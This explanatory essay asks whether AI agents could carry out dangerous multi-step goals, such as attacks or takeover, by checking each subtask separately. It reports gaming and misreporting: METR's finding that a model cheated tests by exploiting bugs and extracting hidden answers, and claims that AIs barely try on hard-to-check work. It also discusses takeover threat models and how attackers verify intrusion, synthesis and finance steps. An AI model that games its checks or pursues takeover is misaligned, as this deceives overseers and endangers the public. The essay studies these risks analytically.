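# Dangerous open-world goals broken into individually checkable subtasks

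## The argument and the objection it answers

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers increasingly connect these models to tools that run code, open web pages or send messages, and they call the combination an agent. Much of the debate about the dangers of agents is about whether one could plan and complete a harmful project of many steps, either because a person misused it or because it pursued an aim its developers never intended. Some sceptics argue that it could not, because nobody can test a plan for a large attack or a takeover of society in the real world before trying it, and a system that cannot test its plans cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

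One reply is that the whole plan cannot be tested, but that this matters little because each part may be tested separately. The parts might be working software, access to a computer system, a synthesised substance and a transfer of money. On this view, an agent that can get every part right has little need to test the whole.

### The missing world model

The objection starts from prediction. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who received the Turing Award in 2018, gave a definition in a lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports: a world model takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. As a formula, it is a function $f$ with

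$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action at that step. A planner that has $f$ can try a plan without carrying it out. It starts from the present state, applies $f$ once for each action, and looks at whether the goal holds in the last state. Without $f$, a plan that would work and a plan that would fail are just two plausible pieces of text. LeCun's claim about today's agents is that almost none of them can predict the outcome of their actions.

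*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to the psychologist Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and to Tolman's 1948 work, in which rats that had learned a maze took shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers disagree about whether language models contain such a model. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that there is no standard method for finding out, partly because people define the notion so vaguely.

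In an interview with TIME in early 2024, LeCun said that language models "can't plan anything other than things they've been trained on"; the magazine also reported that he finds the idea of an existential risk from AI "preposterous". Together, these views imply the objection that a system that can't predict outcomes can't choose among plans, and so can't succeed with a plan as long and as novel as a takeover would need. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim that no computer can run an adequate mathematical model of a system like the human brain. If they are right, some steps of any plan for world domination could not be computed.

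At Brown, though, LeCun drew a different conclusion from the same premise. He said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences might be dangerous. This concern about accidents is compatible with the sceptics' claims about deliberate plans, since the objection covers only harm that requires a long plan.

### Verifiers, closed worlds and open ones

A verifier is a procedure that takes a proposed result and accepts or rejects it. A spell-checker is one, though it will accept "form" where the writer meant "from". A *sound* verifier never accepts a wrong result: multiplying two numbers to confirm that they are factors of a third is a sound check. (A sound verifier may still turn away some right results.)

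Planning research has sound verifiers for entire plans. Researchers write the task in a formal language, PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), which specifies the objects, the starting state, the goal, and each action's conditions and effects. A program called VAL steps through a proposed plan and accepts it only if each action's conditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. In effect, the PDDL file is $f$. This works because the planner already knows all the relevant facts and which actions are possible, and only has to deliberate, a feature of such problems that Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. Such problems are set in a closed world, whereas in an open world nobody can list the relevant facts, actors and possible events in advance.

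An example from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, shows the difference. The plan is to load a package onto a truck in Paris, drive to London and unload it. VAL will pass this plan if the file records a connection between the two cities. If a strike has closed the Channel crossing, VAL will still pass the plan because the file doesn't include strikes, even though the package can't reach London. VAL is sound, but soundness is always relative to a description of the task, which people write or at least sign off. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) warns that a person may certify an incorrect domain model and later get undesirable plans from it. A plan that depends on how people will react would need a very rich description. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world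 model must cover the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one.

A *checkable subtask* is a step whose result a verifier can judge easily, repeatedly and before anything irreversible happens. An *irreversible step* is one that nobody can retry after a failure, because the failure changes the world or alerts someone. A plan's *glue* is what it needs beyond its checked steps, namely coordination, timing and people's responses. For example, the host of a surprise party can check the booking, the chairs and the cake the day before, but can't check that forty guests will keep quiet and arrive before the guest of honour, or that the guest of honour will be pleased. If the secret gets out, the host can't retry the surprise.

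### Proposing and checking: the LLM-Modulo design

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known scheme for getting good plans from a system that cannot judge them. It argues that language models can neither plan nor verify plans by themselves. On average, only about 12 per cent of GPT-4's plans ran without error and reached the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test in which the planner restacks blocks into a given arrangement, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems without a worked example. When the researchers renamed the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planner, it solved one. On graph-colouring puzzles, GPT-4 did worse when it reviewed its own answers than when it gave a single answer, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

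Their remedy takes the judging away from the model:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Translation modules, often language models themselves, put the plan into the form that each critic can read.
3. A bank of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness: whether each action's conditions hold, whether the timing and resources work out, whether code passes its unit tests. Soft critics judge style and preference, and a language model may play that part.
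4. If every hard critic accepts, the plan goes to the user or to whatever will carry it out.
5. If not, the critics report. A report may be a bare "try again", one error, a full list of errors, or a suggested repair. A controller merges the reports into a new prompt, and the loop returns to the first step.

Any plan the loop accepts is as sound as the hard critics, but the model must eventually propose a plan that passes them. With VAL as the critic, success in Blocksworld rose to 82 per cent within 15 rounds, and in a logistics domain to 70 per cent. In the version of Blocksworld with the misleading names, it reached only about 10 per cent because the model rarely proposed an acceptable plan.

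This weakens the simplest form of the objection, because the generator does not have to tell good plans from bad ones if something else can. But LLM-Modulo is not itself the reply to the objection. VAL checks the *whole* Blocksworld plan against a complete description of a world made of blocks. The sceptics deny that anyone has such a critic for the open world, and Kambhampati and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Using NASA's mission planning as their example, they say that critics, human and automated, can at best issue certificates of "no objection", each from its own point of view. Such certificates fall well short of showing that a plan works. Their impact statement foresees no obvious harm from the design, "unless of course the plans are aimed at achieving malicious goals", and does not discuss that case further.

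### Planning results since 2024

The claim that models cannot plan alone began to weaken within months and is now outdated, at least for closed worlds. Valmeekam and colleagues, who include some of the researchers behind LLM-Modulo, tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the standard Blocksworld problems and 52.8 per cent of those with misleading names. On 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6 per cent. They also gave it 100 problems with no solution. It identified 27 as unsolvable, but for 54 it wrote a complete plan that could not work, which is the failure the objection predicts.

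Corrêa and colleagues used 360 new, much harder tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some had hundreds of blocks. VAL checked every plan. The comparison included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 competition, each with 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
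| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans ran to 1,729 steps. The models used far more computing power than the conventional planners, and the test asked for any valid plan, not the shortest. Even so, the results in the right-hand column are hard to explain if models only retrieve plans they have seen. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight domains from their structure despite the random names, but on the other four it lost only seven tasks in total. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reasoning models did much better than LAMA on complex problems with several goals. External planning systems still help some models a great deal and others hardly at all. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic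 Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 improved substantially with a planning pipeline, while Gemini-3-flash averaged 97 per cent on four sets of tasks with or without it.

Some evidence supports the other side. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) optimised symbol renamings to cause failures, and strong planners failed. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) had models plan routes over a graph of real-world knowledge, and Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on fewer than 30 per cent of the hard instances. They started with sensible strategies but tended to get stuck in loops after a failure. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) concludes that it is still uncertain how scale and reasoning traces affect planning, though the planning evaluations it cites for this cover only GPT-3 through o1-type models.

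The looping is the most relevant of these results, because plans go wrong in an open world and need changing. The successes with PDDL do not refute LeCun either. Every one of those tasks includes a complete statement of the rules, so the scores show only that a current model can often work out the consequences of given rules over hundreds of steps. Nobody has written such a statement for how a bank's staff or a government in a crisis will behave.

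### The reply in four premises

No single author appears to have set out the reply in full, so the version below is a reconstruction, in the form that makes its claims easiest to test.

1. The dangerous goal divides into steps.
2. Most of the steps have cheap checks.
3. If every checkable step passes its check, that nearly suffices for the whole plan to work.
4. Retries, feedback from the world, or people can supply whatever is still missing.

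Therefore the lack of a verifier for the whole plan is no barrier.

"Divides" here means that the agent splits the work to check it. Splitting work to keep a safeguard from flagging any single part as harmful is a separate detection problem, and the argument does not depend on it.

The claim that a goal divides into steps is nearly trivial, since any plan is a list of steps. The reply works only if the goal is divided into steps that can each be checked, and someone has to produce that division. Testing a piece of code will not reveal that the plan called for the wrong code.

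The claim that most steps are easy to check is most plausible for software, where a program runs or crashes in seconds and the agent can try again. But a plan with nineteen checked steps can still fail on the twentieth, and the unchecked work may be what agents do worst. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt, writing for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that AIs seem barely to try on tasks that are very hard to check, especially conceptual writing, which no program can grade.

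Composition, the inference from "each step passes its check" to "the whole plan works", carries most of the weight. Let $C$ be the event that every checkable step is right and $W$ the event that the plan works. If the plan cannot work unless those steps are right, then

$$P(W) = P(C) \cdot P(W \mid C).$$

Better verifiers and more attempts at each step raise $P(C)$, possibly to nearly 1. They do not raise $P(W \mid C)$, the chance that correct pieces make a working whole, which depends on interactions between subgoals and on all of the glue. The third premise is that this probability is high. The Blocksworld results provide no evidence about it, because VAL checked the pieces and the whole together.

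The last premise relies on retries, feedback and human coordination to cover the shortfall, and these three kinds of help are very different. A retry is useful only if the failed attempt left the world roughly as it was, and feedback has to arrive while there is still time to act on it. If people do the coordinating, the conclusion is about what a person or group could do with an AI's help, rather than what an agent could do *end to end*, from the first step to the final objective without human help. Both possibilities are worth worrying about, but evidence for one is weak evidence for the other.

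A defender can fairly say that the objection proves too much, since no general or company founder has ever had a sound verifier for a whole campaign or business, and some of them succeeded. The sceptic's best answer is that those people had a substitute, a rough sense of how other people would behave, and that language models lack it. The disagreement is therefore about how good a substitute for $f$ an agent needs where checks are unavailable. Either way, the premises show at most that the lack of a verifier is not a decisive barrier, which is a weaker claim than "no barrier".

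### An attack and a takeover

How much glue a plan needs depends on its goal, and "catastrophe" often refers to two different kinds of goal. A bounded attack aims at an event, such as taking down a service, stealing data from a network or moving money. The event either has happened or has not, and once it has, the attacker may need nothing further from anyone. A takeover requires lasting control over people. It has no final state at which a check could return "accept", because those people keep responding, and the plan has to keep working against responses that did not exist when the agent made it. The four premises could therefore hold for many bounded attacks and fail for every takeover.

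The closest thing to a published dispute over the argument is an exchange about AI takeover in the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* at LessWrong, a discussion forum. A reader objected that any takeover would need a large conspiracy among agents, that they knew of no conspiracy that had succeeded with such careless participants, and that basically nothing in the real world, as opposed to software, is easy to check. Greenblatt answered that the scenario requires AIs wildly more capable than today's. In his scenario, these AIs run everything and each wants to take over, while humans barely understand what is going on.

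This answer does not rely on easy checks. A system superhuman in nearly everything would presumably predict people well enough to do without them, and whether such a system is coming is a separate question. The four premises matter for much less capable agents, whose abilities are strongest on tasks that can be tested.

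## What makes a subtask checkable

The reply's second premise is that most steps of a dangerous plan can be checked with little time or effort. That depends on what the check has to show. A test suite can show within seconds that a program gives the right output for the suite's inputs, but not that the program will still work next week on a stranger's computer, which the plan may require.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

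In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. A team of engineers needs years to build a website like Instagram, but any visitor can quickly see whether it works. Wei also gives examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people.

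Wei's "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He has reinforcement learning in mind, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever scored well. This can't work without something that produces the scores. He lists five properties that make a task suitable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
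2. Speed: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: a verifier can check many solutions at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: the check ranks solutions, where a simpler check would only pass or fail them.

His evidence is that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years have every property except the graded reward, and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also remarks that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens the evidence quite a bit, because if researchers mostly test AI on checkable tasks, their results can't show how it does on other tasks.

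The five properties are also about training, and their importance differs when an agent is carrying out a plan. The agent needs only one good result for each step, so it matters less whether a verifier can handle thousands of candidates at once. Noise matters more, because a few wrong verdicts have little effect on training when many others are right, but a plan can fail if it uses a single program that the verifier wrongly accepted.

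People can also make a subtask easier to check by preparing in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a coding problem. According to *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026), language models can now write many of the tests for a larger software system almost automatically, and agents then alternate between generating and checking until the result is satisfactory. This supports the premise well for software, but whoever writes the tests decides what counts as correct. A model working from a wrong interpretation of the task will probably write tests with the same error. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make a similar point about firms that use AI to check AI. Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that they call this a "tempting shortcut", because two systems with the same assumptions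 can reinforce each other's errors.

### Showing that something exists and showing that nothing does

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that verification is not easier than generation in general. His example is computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually finish. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints a greeting will do, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts. Prime numbers give another example. A computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but there is no known quick way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors.

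The usual answer is that people who delegate work don't have to judge every possible program. If a programmer hands over something baffling, the client can send it back and ask for a program that obviously halts. If whoever multiplied the primes also supplies them, the check becomes trivial again. In the discussion of *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, one contributor attributes much of the disagreement to the word "problem". In complexity theory, a problem is a formal question with a class of instances, while choosing a fridge is a problem in a much looser sense. For some formal problems, such as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, checking an answer is probably hard.

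People who work on overseeing AI also disagree about how widely the general rule applies that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, accepts exceptions such as encryption, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims that evaluating is still easier for the tasks people care about, including academic research. A member of his audience pointed out that cryptography also has examples that fit the rule, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature and anyone can verify it.

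Most of this dispute is about whether people can supervise AI systems. An attacker's position is different, but the form of a claim still affects whether it can be checked. Whoever finds a security hole in software can demonstrate it, but no demonstration can establish that the software has none, because that is a claim about every possible input. In Wei's Instagram example, a visitor can see in a minute that photographs load, but can't see that strangers have no way to read private messages.

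This supports the reply, because much of what an attacker must establish can be shown by demonstration. An attacker needs to find only one hole, while a defender has to rule out all of them. The attacker also needs only a tool that is good enough, so there is no need to compare it with the alternatives. But a plan also depends on nobody noticing, no defender changing the system in the meantime, and no later step undoing an earlier one. These conditions are as hard for an attacker to check as the absence of holes is for a defender. The premise is therefore much more plausible for the tools a plan uses than for the assumption that nothing will interrupt the plan.

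### Slow, costly, one-off and adversarial checks

People who call a task "hard to verify" may have any of several obstacles in mind, and different things remove them.

Some checks are slow, as with the diet. Anyone can easily check a ten-year forecast, but only after ten years, and extra computing power doesn't shorten the wait. In a plan with many steps, the result of a slow check may also be out of date, because the world changes during the wait.

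Other checks take a lot of work. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, but a person with enough assistants can finish in an afternoon. Cheaper AI labour should have the most effect on these checks, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a lasting barrier.

When a goal can be attempted only once, testing a plan by carrying it out uses up the attempt. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to a patient is very informative, but the patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe, but they may not respond as the patient would. The note is about alignment research, where the most direct experiment would be to release a misaligned superintelligence and see what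 happens. The trade-off also applies to an attacker, who risks exposure with every direct test.

Some checks are adversarial, meaning somebody else has an interest in the verdict and can influence what the verifier sees. An auditor examining a fraudulent company's books is in this position. In an attack the roles are reversed, and the attacker has to interpret evidence that a defender may have arranged, such as a decoy system that seems to hold valuable data. Spending more money or being more patient does not necessarily help the verifier, since the other side can do the same.

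A subtask doesn't meet the definition of checkable if its check is slow and expensive, because such a check is hard to run and repeat, or if it can be checked only once, because that check comes too late. An adversarial check can meet every part of the definition and still give the wrong answer.

### Three things a check can establish

Suppose a town wants a new road sign that makes drivers slow down at a dangerous junction. An inspector can check whether the sign's size, colour and reflectivity meet the standard. The town can also test on a track whether drivers see it in time, or install it at the junction and count the accidents over the next few years. A sign can meet the standard but still be hard to see at dusk, and drivers who slow down for it on the track may ignore it on their way to work.

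A check can accordingly be at one of three levels:

- A *specification check* establishes that an artefact meets a written description.
- A *copy check* establishes that it works in a copy of the target or of the setting.
- An *effect check* establishes that it has the wanted effect in the world.

One level of checking is easy to mistake for another. *LLM’s Verification Problem* gives web search as an example of simple checking, since a person who doubts that a link is real can click on it. Clicking settles whether the page exists, but not whether it supports the claim the model attached to it or whether that claim is true. *LLM verification* (2025) draws a related line between internal properties, such as whether an email sounds polite, and external properties, such as whether its recipient will pay the invoice. Human judgement is the final authority on internal properties, so checking them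 takes little effort. For external properties the answer lies in the world, and checking them takes a lot of effort.

Most demonstrations of easy checking test a step against a specification or on a copy. Checking the effect of a harmful step usually means carrying out the step for real, so the agent learns whether it worked only after it has acted. This is sometimes acceptable. For example, a failed web request may have no consequences, and the agent can send another. But an irreversible step that can be checked only by its effect is not a checkable subtask, however quick and clear the result is.

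### Code, intrusion, synthesis and finance

For code, the specification check is the strongest of the three levels and requires by far the fewest resources. It shows how a program behaves on particular inputs. Running the program on a copy of the target machine shows more if the copy is accurate, but small differences matter. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) mentions that some tests in a well-known coding benchmark failed spuriously depending on the operating system (Linux or Windows) or the version of the programming language.

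For intrusion, the check must establish whether an agent can reach something the system is supposed to protect. Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, a benchmark of attacking skill, runs real phones, databases and other systems under controlled conditions and hides a value in each one that appears only if the agent achieves the set objective. An agent can't earn the value by describing a plausible attack, so this is about as good as a check on a copy of the real system gets. Irregular cautions that finding a flaw doesn't show that an attack is possible, since the flawed code may not run in the version people use, or may give an attacker nothing useful. Results also go out of date as systems change and flaws become public, so Irregular does not compare a June run of one model with a September run of another, even on the same snapshot of the benchmark. In the real system, the agent can usually tell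 at once whether it has got in, but it can't tell nearly as easily whether anyone has noticed, and Irregular describes tests of that only as a possible extension.

For synthesis, a specification check determines whether a sample is the intended substance and meets a quality standard. This takes instruments, materials and someone who can use them, and a result may take hours or days, where a software test takes seconds. A copy check would use a stand-in for the real setting, such as a dish in place of a patient, but many drugs have done well in the dish and badly in people. The effect in the world remains unknown until someone uses the substance. The premise is weaker for synthesis than for the other three kinds of step, though a person can still discard a failed sample and start again if materials and time allow.

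Finance has both very easy and very hard checks. A program can instantly confirm that a set of accounts balances or that a payment order is complete. The note on automating alignment compares three ways of training an AI to make money, from the least to the most direct and risky: increasing the value of a virtual trading wallet, doing the same with a real wallet, and raising a company's valuation by any legal means. The virtual wallet is a copy check, and it omits the market's reaction because nobody buys or sells in response to imaginary trades. This omission can be serious. Murray reports that Catalini points to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems failed in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. With real money, a balance shows that a payment has arrived, but a bank may still freeze or reverse it, depending on people who may not have looked at it yet.

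### When the verifier is wrong

So far the checks have been reliable about whatever they measure. Real ones make mistakes, and the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences for a plan. Let $p$ be the share of an agent's candidate results that are right, $a$ the probability that the verifier accepts a right result, and $b$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the agent keeps trying, independently each time, until the verifier accepts something, then the probability that the accepted result is right is

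$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

For a sound verifier $b = 0$, so the probability that an accepted result is right is 1 for any $a > 0$. A sound verifier that rejects most right results only makes the agent try more often. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts 90 per cent of right results and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If one candidate in 20 is right, about 70 per cent of accepted results are right. If one candidate in 200 is right, the figure falls to about 18 per cent. Further attempts don't improve it, because each one is also another chance to accept a wrong result. A verifier that occasionally accepts wrong results is therefore fine for steps the agent is already good at but poor for the hardest ones, where the plan most needs a verifier.

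The best-documented case of bad checks is in software. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 to get rid of bad tests, and had three expert software engineers review each of 1,699 candidate problems. In February 2026 it published an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly tests that reject correct solutions.

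In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. One test called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had left out, such as repairs to three bugs when the description mentioned only one. OpenAI had picked out problems on which a model struggled, so the 59.4 per cent found faulty is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, had serious faults after three experts had reviewed each one.

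These are almost all wrong rejections, which waste an attacker's time but don't put a broken tool into the plan. The audit also found that passing did not always demonstrate ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one showed that it knew the project's later release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. This is a serious defect in a measure of ability, but it matters less to an attacker who only wants working code, because a remembered fix works as well as a new one. Memory will be of little use, though, against a target nobody has written about.

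OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later withdrew its endorsement after a review found faults in roughly 30 per cent of the tasks, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. If checks for ordinary bug fixes need this much repair, an agent is unlikely to write good ones for an unfamiliar target at the first attempt.

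A capable agent may also look for ways to pass a check without doing the work. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same agent setup. It defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The model included exploits in some intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

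The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

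An agent that cheats by adapting to the verifier raises $b$ in the formula above, possibly by a lot, especially on tasks it can't do honestly. A dangerous plan assembled from such results would contain steps that passed but don't work. However, finding a way around a test environment is itself a kind of intrusion, so METR's standard score counts some behaviour as failure that another evaluation would count as skill.

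METR's results don't show whether agents would cheat on checks that serve their own goals, which matters a good deal for the premise. If models cheat only because someone else set the task, an agent with its own goal might check its work carefully, just as a student who copies exam answers would have no reason to cheat on a blood test. If training has given models a general habit of trying to pass checks rather than do the work correctly, that habit may carry over to checks they write for themselves.

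### Laboratory work with good checks

Even a reliable check helps only someone who can eventually produce a result that passes. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest randomised trial so far of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience five tasks that together model a biological workflow with potential for misuse. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without their usual safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without staff guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

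The checks were better than most beginners could get working alone. The researchers set explicit success criteria, staff measured the samples without knowing which group they came from, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the language-model group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

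This null result is weak evidence that the models were useless, because hardly anyone in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent with the internet and 40.4 per cent with language models. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, they estimated the models' effect on a typical task as a factor of 1.4, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages they tracked. These models probably helped these novices somewhat, but a large benefit is unlikely.

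The low completion in both groups matters more for the premise than the difference between them. Repeated attempts and an objective verdict were not enough, plausibly because the verdict carried so little information. The critics in LLM-Modulo could return a full list of errors, whereas a beginner learns from a failed measurement that something went wrong but seldom what. The models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used them requested their first materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones about as often. An expert might have caught such mistakes before starting.

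This result has limits because the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Experienced people, or a laboratory with more automation, might also do far better with the same advice. On the other hand, the trial made the work easier than in reality, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the tasks separately rather than as one workflow.

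On this evidence, the premise holds well for code and bookkeeping. It holds for intrusion when an accurate copy of the target is available, and it is doubtful for synthesis.

| Kind of step | Meets its specification | Works in a copy | Has the wanted effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Fast and cheap, but tests can be wrong or incomplete | Usually cheap, but small differences from the real machine matter | Known only once the program runs in the real setting |
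| Intrusion | Can show that a flaw exists, which is less than an attack | Strong evidence for a while, if the copy is accurate | Access is usually obvious at once, detection is not, and a failed attempt may alert someone |
| Synthesis | Needs instruments, skill and time | Slow and costly, and stand-ins can mislead | Known only after use, which nobody can undo |
| Finance | Fast and cheap | Cheap, but a simulated market does not react | A balance is easy to read, but a later freeze or reversal is hard to foresee |

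## When checked steps add up to a working plan

The reply's third premise is that if every checkable step passes its check, the whole plan will very probably work. Computer scientists have studied this inference since the late 1960s, because people also build and test large programs one part at a time. In each of the resulting theories, whether correct parts guarantee a correct whole depends on conditions between the parts, which a check on a single part can't establish.

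Suppose a hospital has to move to a new building between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. One team moves the patients, another moves the equipment, and others prepare the new wards, transfer the records and close the old building. The managers test each task in the weeks before the move, and every task passes, but the move can still fail in more than one way.

### One step after another

The rule for steps in sequence dates from 1969, when the computer scientist Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation for what a piece of a program achieves. In its present form, $\{P\}\,S\,\{Q\}$ means that if $P$ is true before $S$ runs, then $Q$ is true when $S$ finishes. His rule of composition is

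$$\frac{\{P\}\,S_1\,\{Q\} \qquad \{Q\}\,S_2\,\{R\}}{\{P\}\,S_1;\,S_2\,\{R\}}$$

where the statement below the line follows from the two above it. If step 1 takes $P$ to $Q$ and step 2 takes $Q$ to $R$, then doing one after the other takes $P$ to $R$.

The rule applies only if $Q$ means the same thing in both places, though it still holds if step 1 achieves more than step 2 needs. Suppose step 1 prepares a new ward, step 2 moves the patients in, and $Q$ is "the ward is ready". The team preparing the ward takes this to mean that the monitors are in place and switched on, while the nurses take it to mean that the monitors also send alarms to their desk. Both teams pass their tests even though nobody has connected the alarms.

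$Q$ must also still be true when step 2 begins. In a simple program, nothing can happen between two steps. Hoare's rules assume that evaluating an expression has no side effects, and he lists parallel execution among the matters they don't cover. In the hospital, someone confirms at six that the ward has oxygen, an engineer closes a valve at eight to test another pipe, and the patients arrive at ten. The oxygen test was sound, but its result may no longer hold when the patients arrive.

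Hoare also points out that his notation describes a program's result only if the program finishes, and that his rules can't prove it will. A plan with a deadline needs proof that it will finish and a limit on how long it takes. For example, a ward that is ready at seven in the morning is too late for a move that has to end at six.

He was nevertheless optimistic about programs. He wrote that once people had proved the program, its compiler and the computer's hardware correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence in the results. He could hope for this because the text of a program, unlike the text of a plan for the open world, determines in principle everything it will do in a given environment.

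### Several teams at once

*An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) extended Hoare's rules to processes that run at the same time. In one example, two processes share a variable $x$, which starts at 0. One process adds 1 and the other adds 2. Anyone who checks them separately will conclude that the first ends with $x = 1$ and the second with $x = 2$. Each conclusion is right if its process runs alone, but both are wrong when the two run together, because $x$ ends at 3.

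The fix is to assume less about $x$ before each addition. The process that adds 1 now assumes only that $x$ is 0 or 2 when it acts, so it ends with 1 or 3. The process that adds 2 assumes only that $x$ is 0 or 1, so it ends with 2 or 3. Neither addition can make the other process's assumption or conclusion false, and 3 is the only value consistent with both conclusions. This works only if nothing can interrupt an addition halfway. If one process reads $x$, the other changes it, and the first then writes back its own result, the other's addition is lost.

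Owicki and Gries call proofs *interference-free* if no action of one process can falsify a condition on which another's proof relies. They test this by checking every condition in one proof against every action of the other process. If ten hospital teams have 20 steps each, every team has 21 conditions (one before each step and one at the end) to check against the other nine teams' 180 actions. A plan with only 200 steps therefore has 37,800 pairs to check. Most pairs are trivial, since the people who move the library won't affect the operating theatres, but someone has to identify the ones that aren't.

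Rehearsals are a poor substitute. Owicki and Gries warn that testing will rarely reveal all the mistakes in a parallel program, because the interactions that would expose them may not occur in the tests. Suppose the new building has one lift large enough for a bed, and a round trip takes four minutes. The patient team needs 90 trips, or six hours, and the equipment team needs 75 trips, or five hours. If they rehearse on different evenings, each finishes well within the nine hours available, and neither rehearsal shows that together they need the lift for eleven hours.

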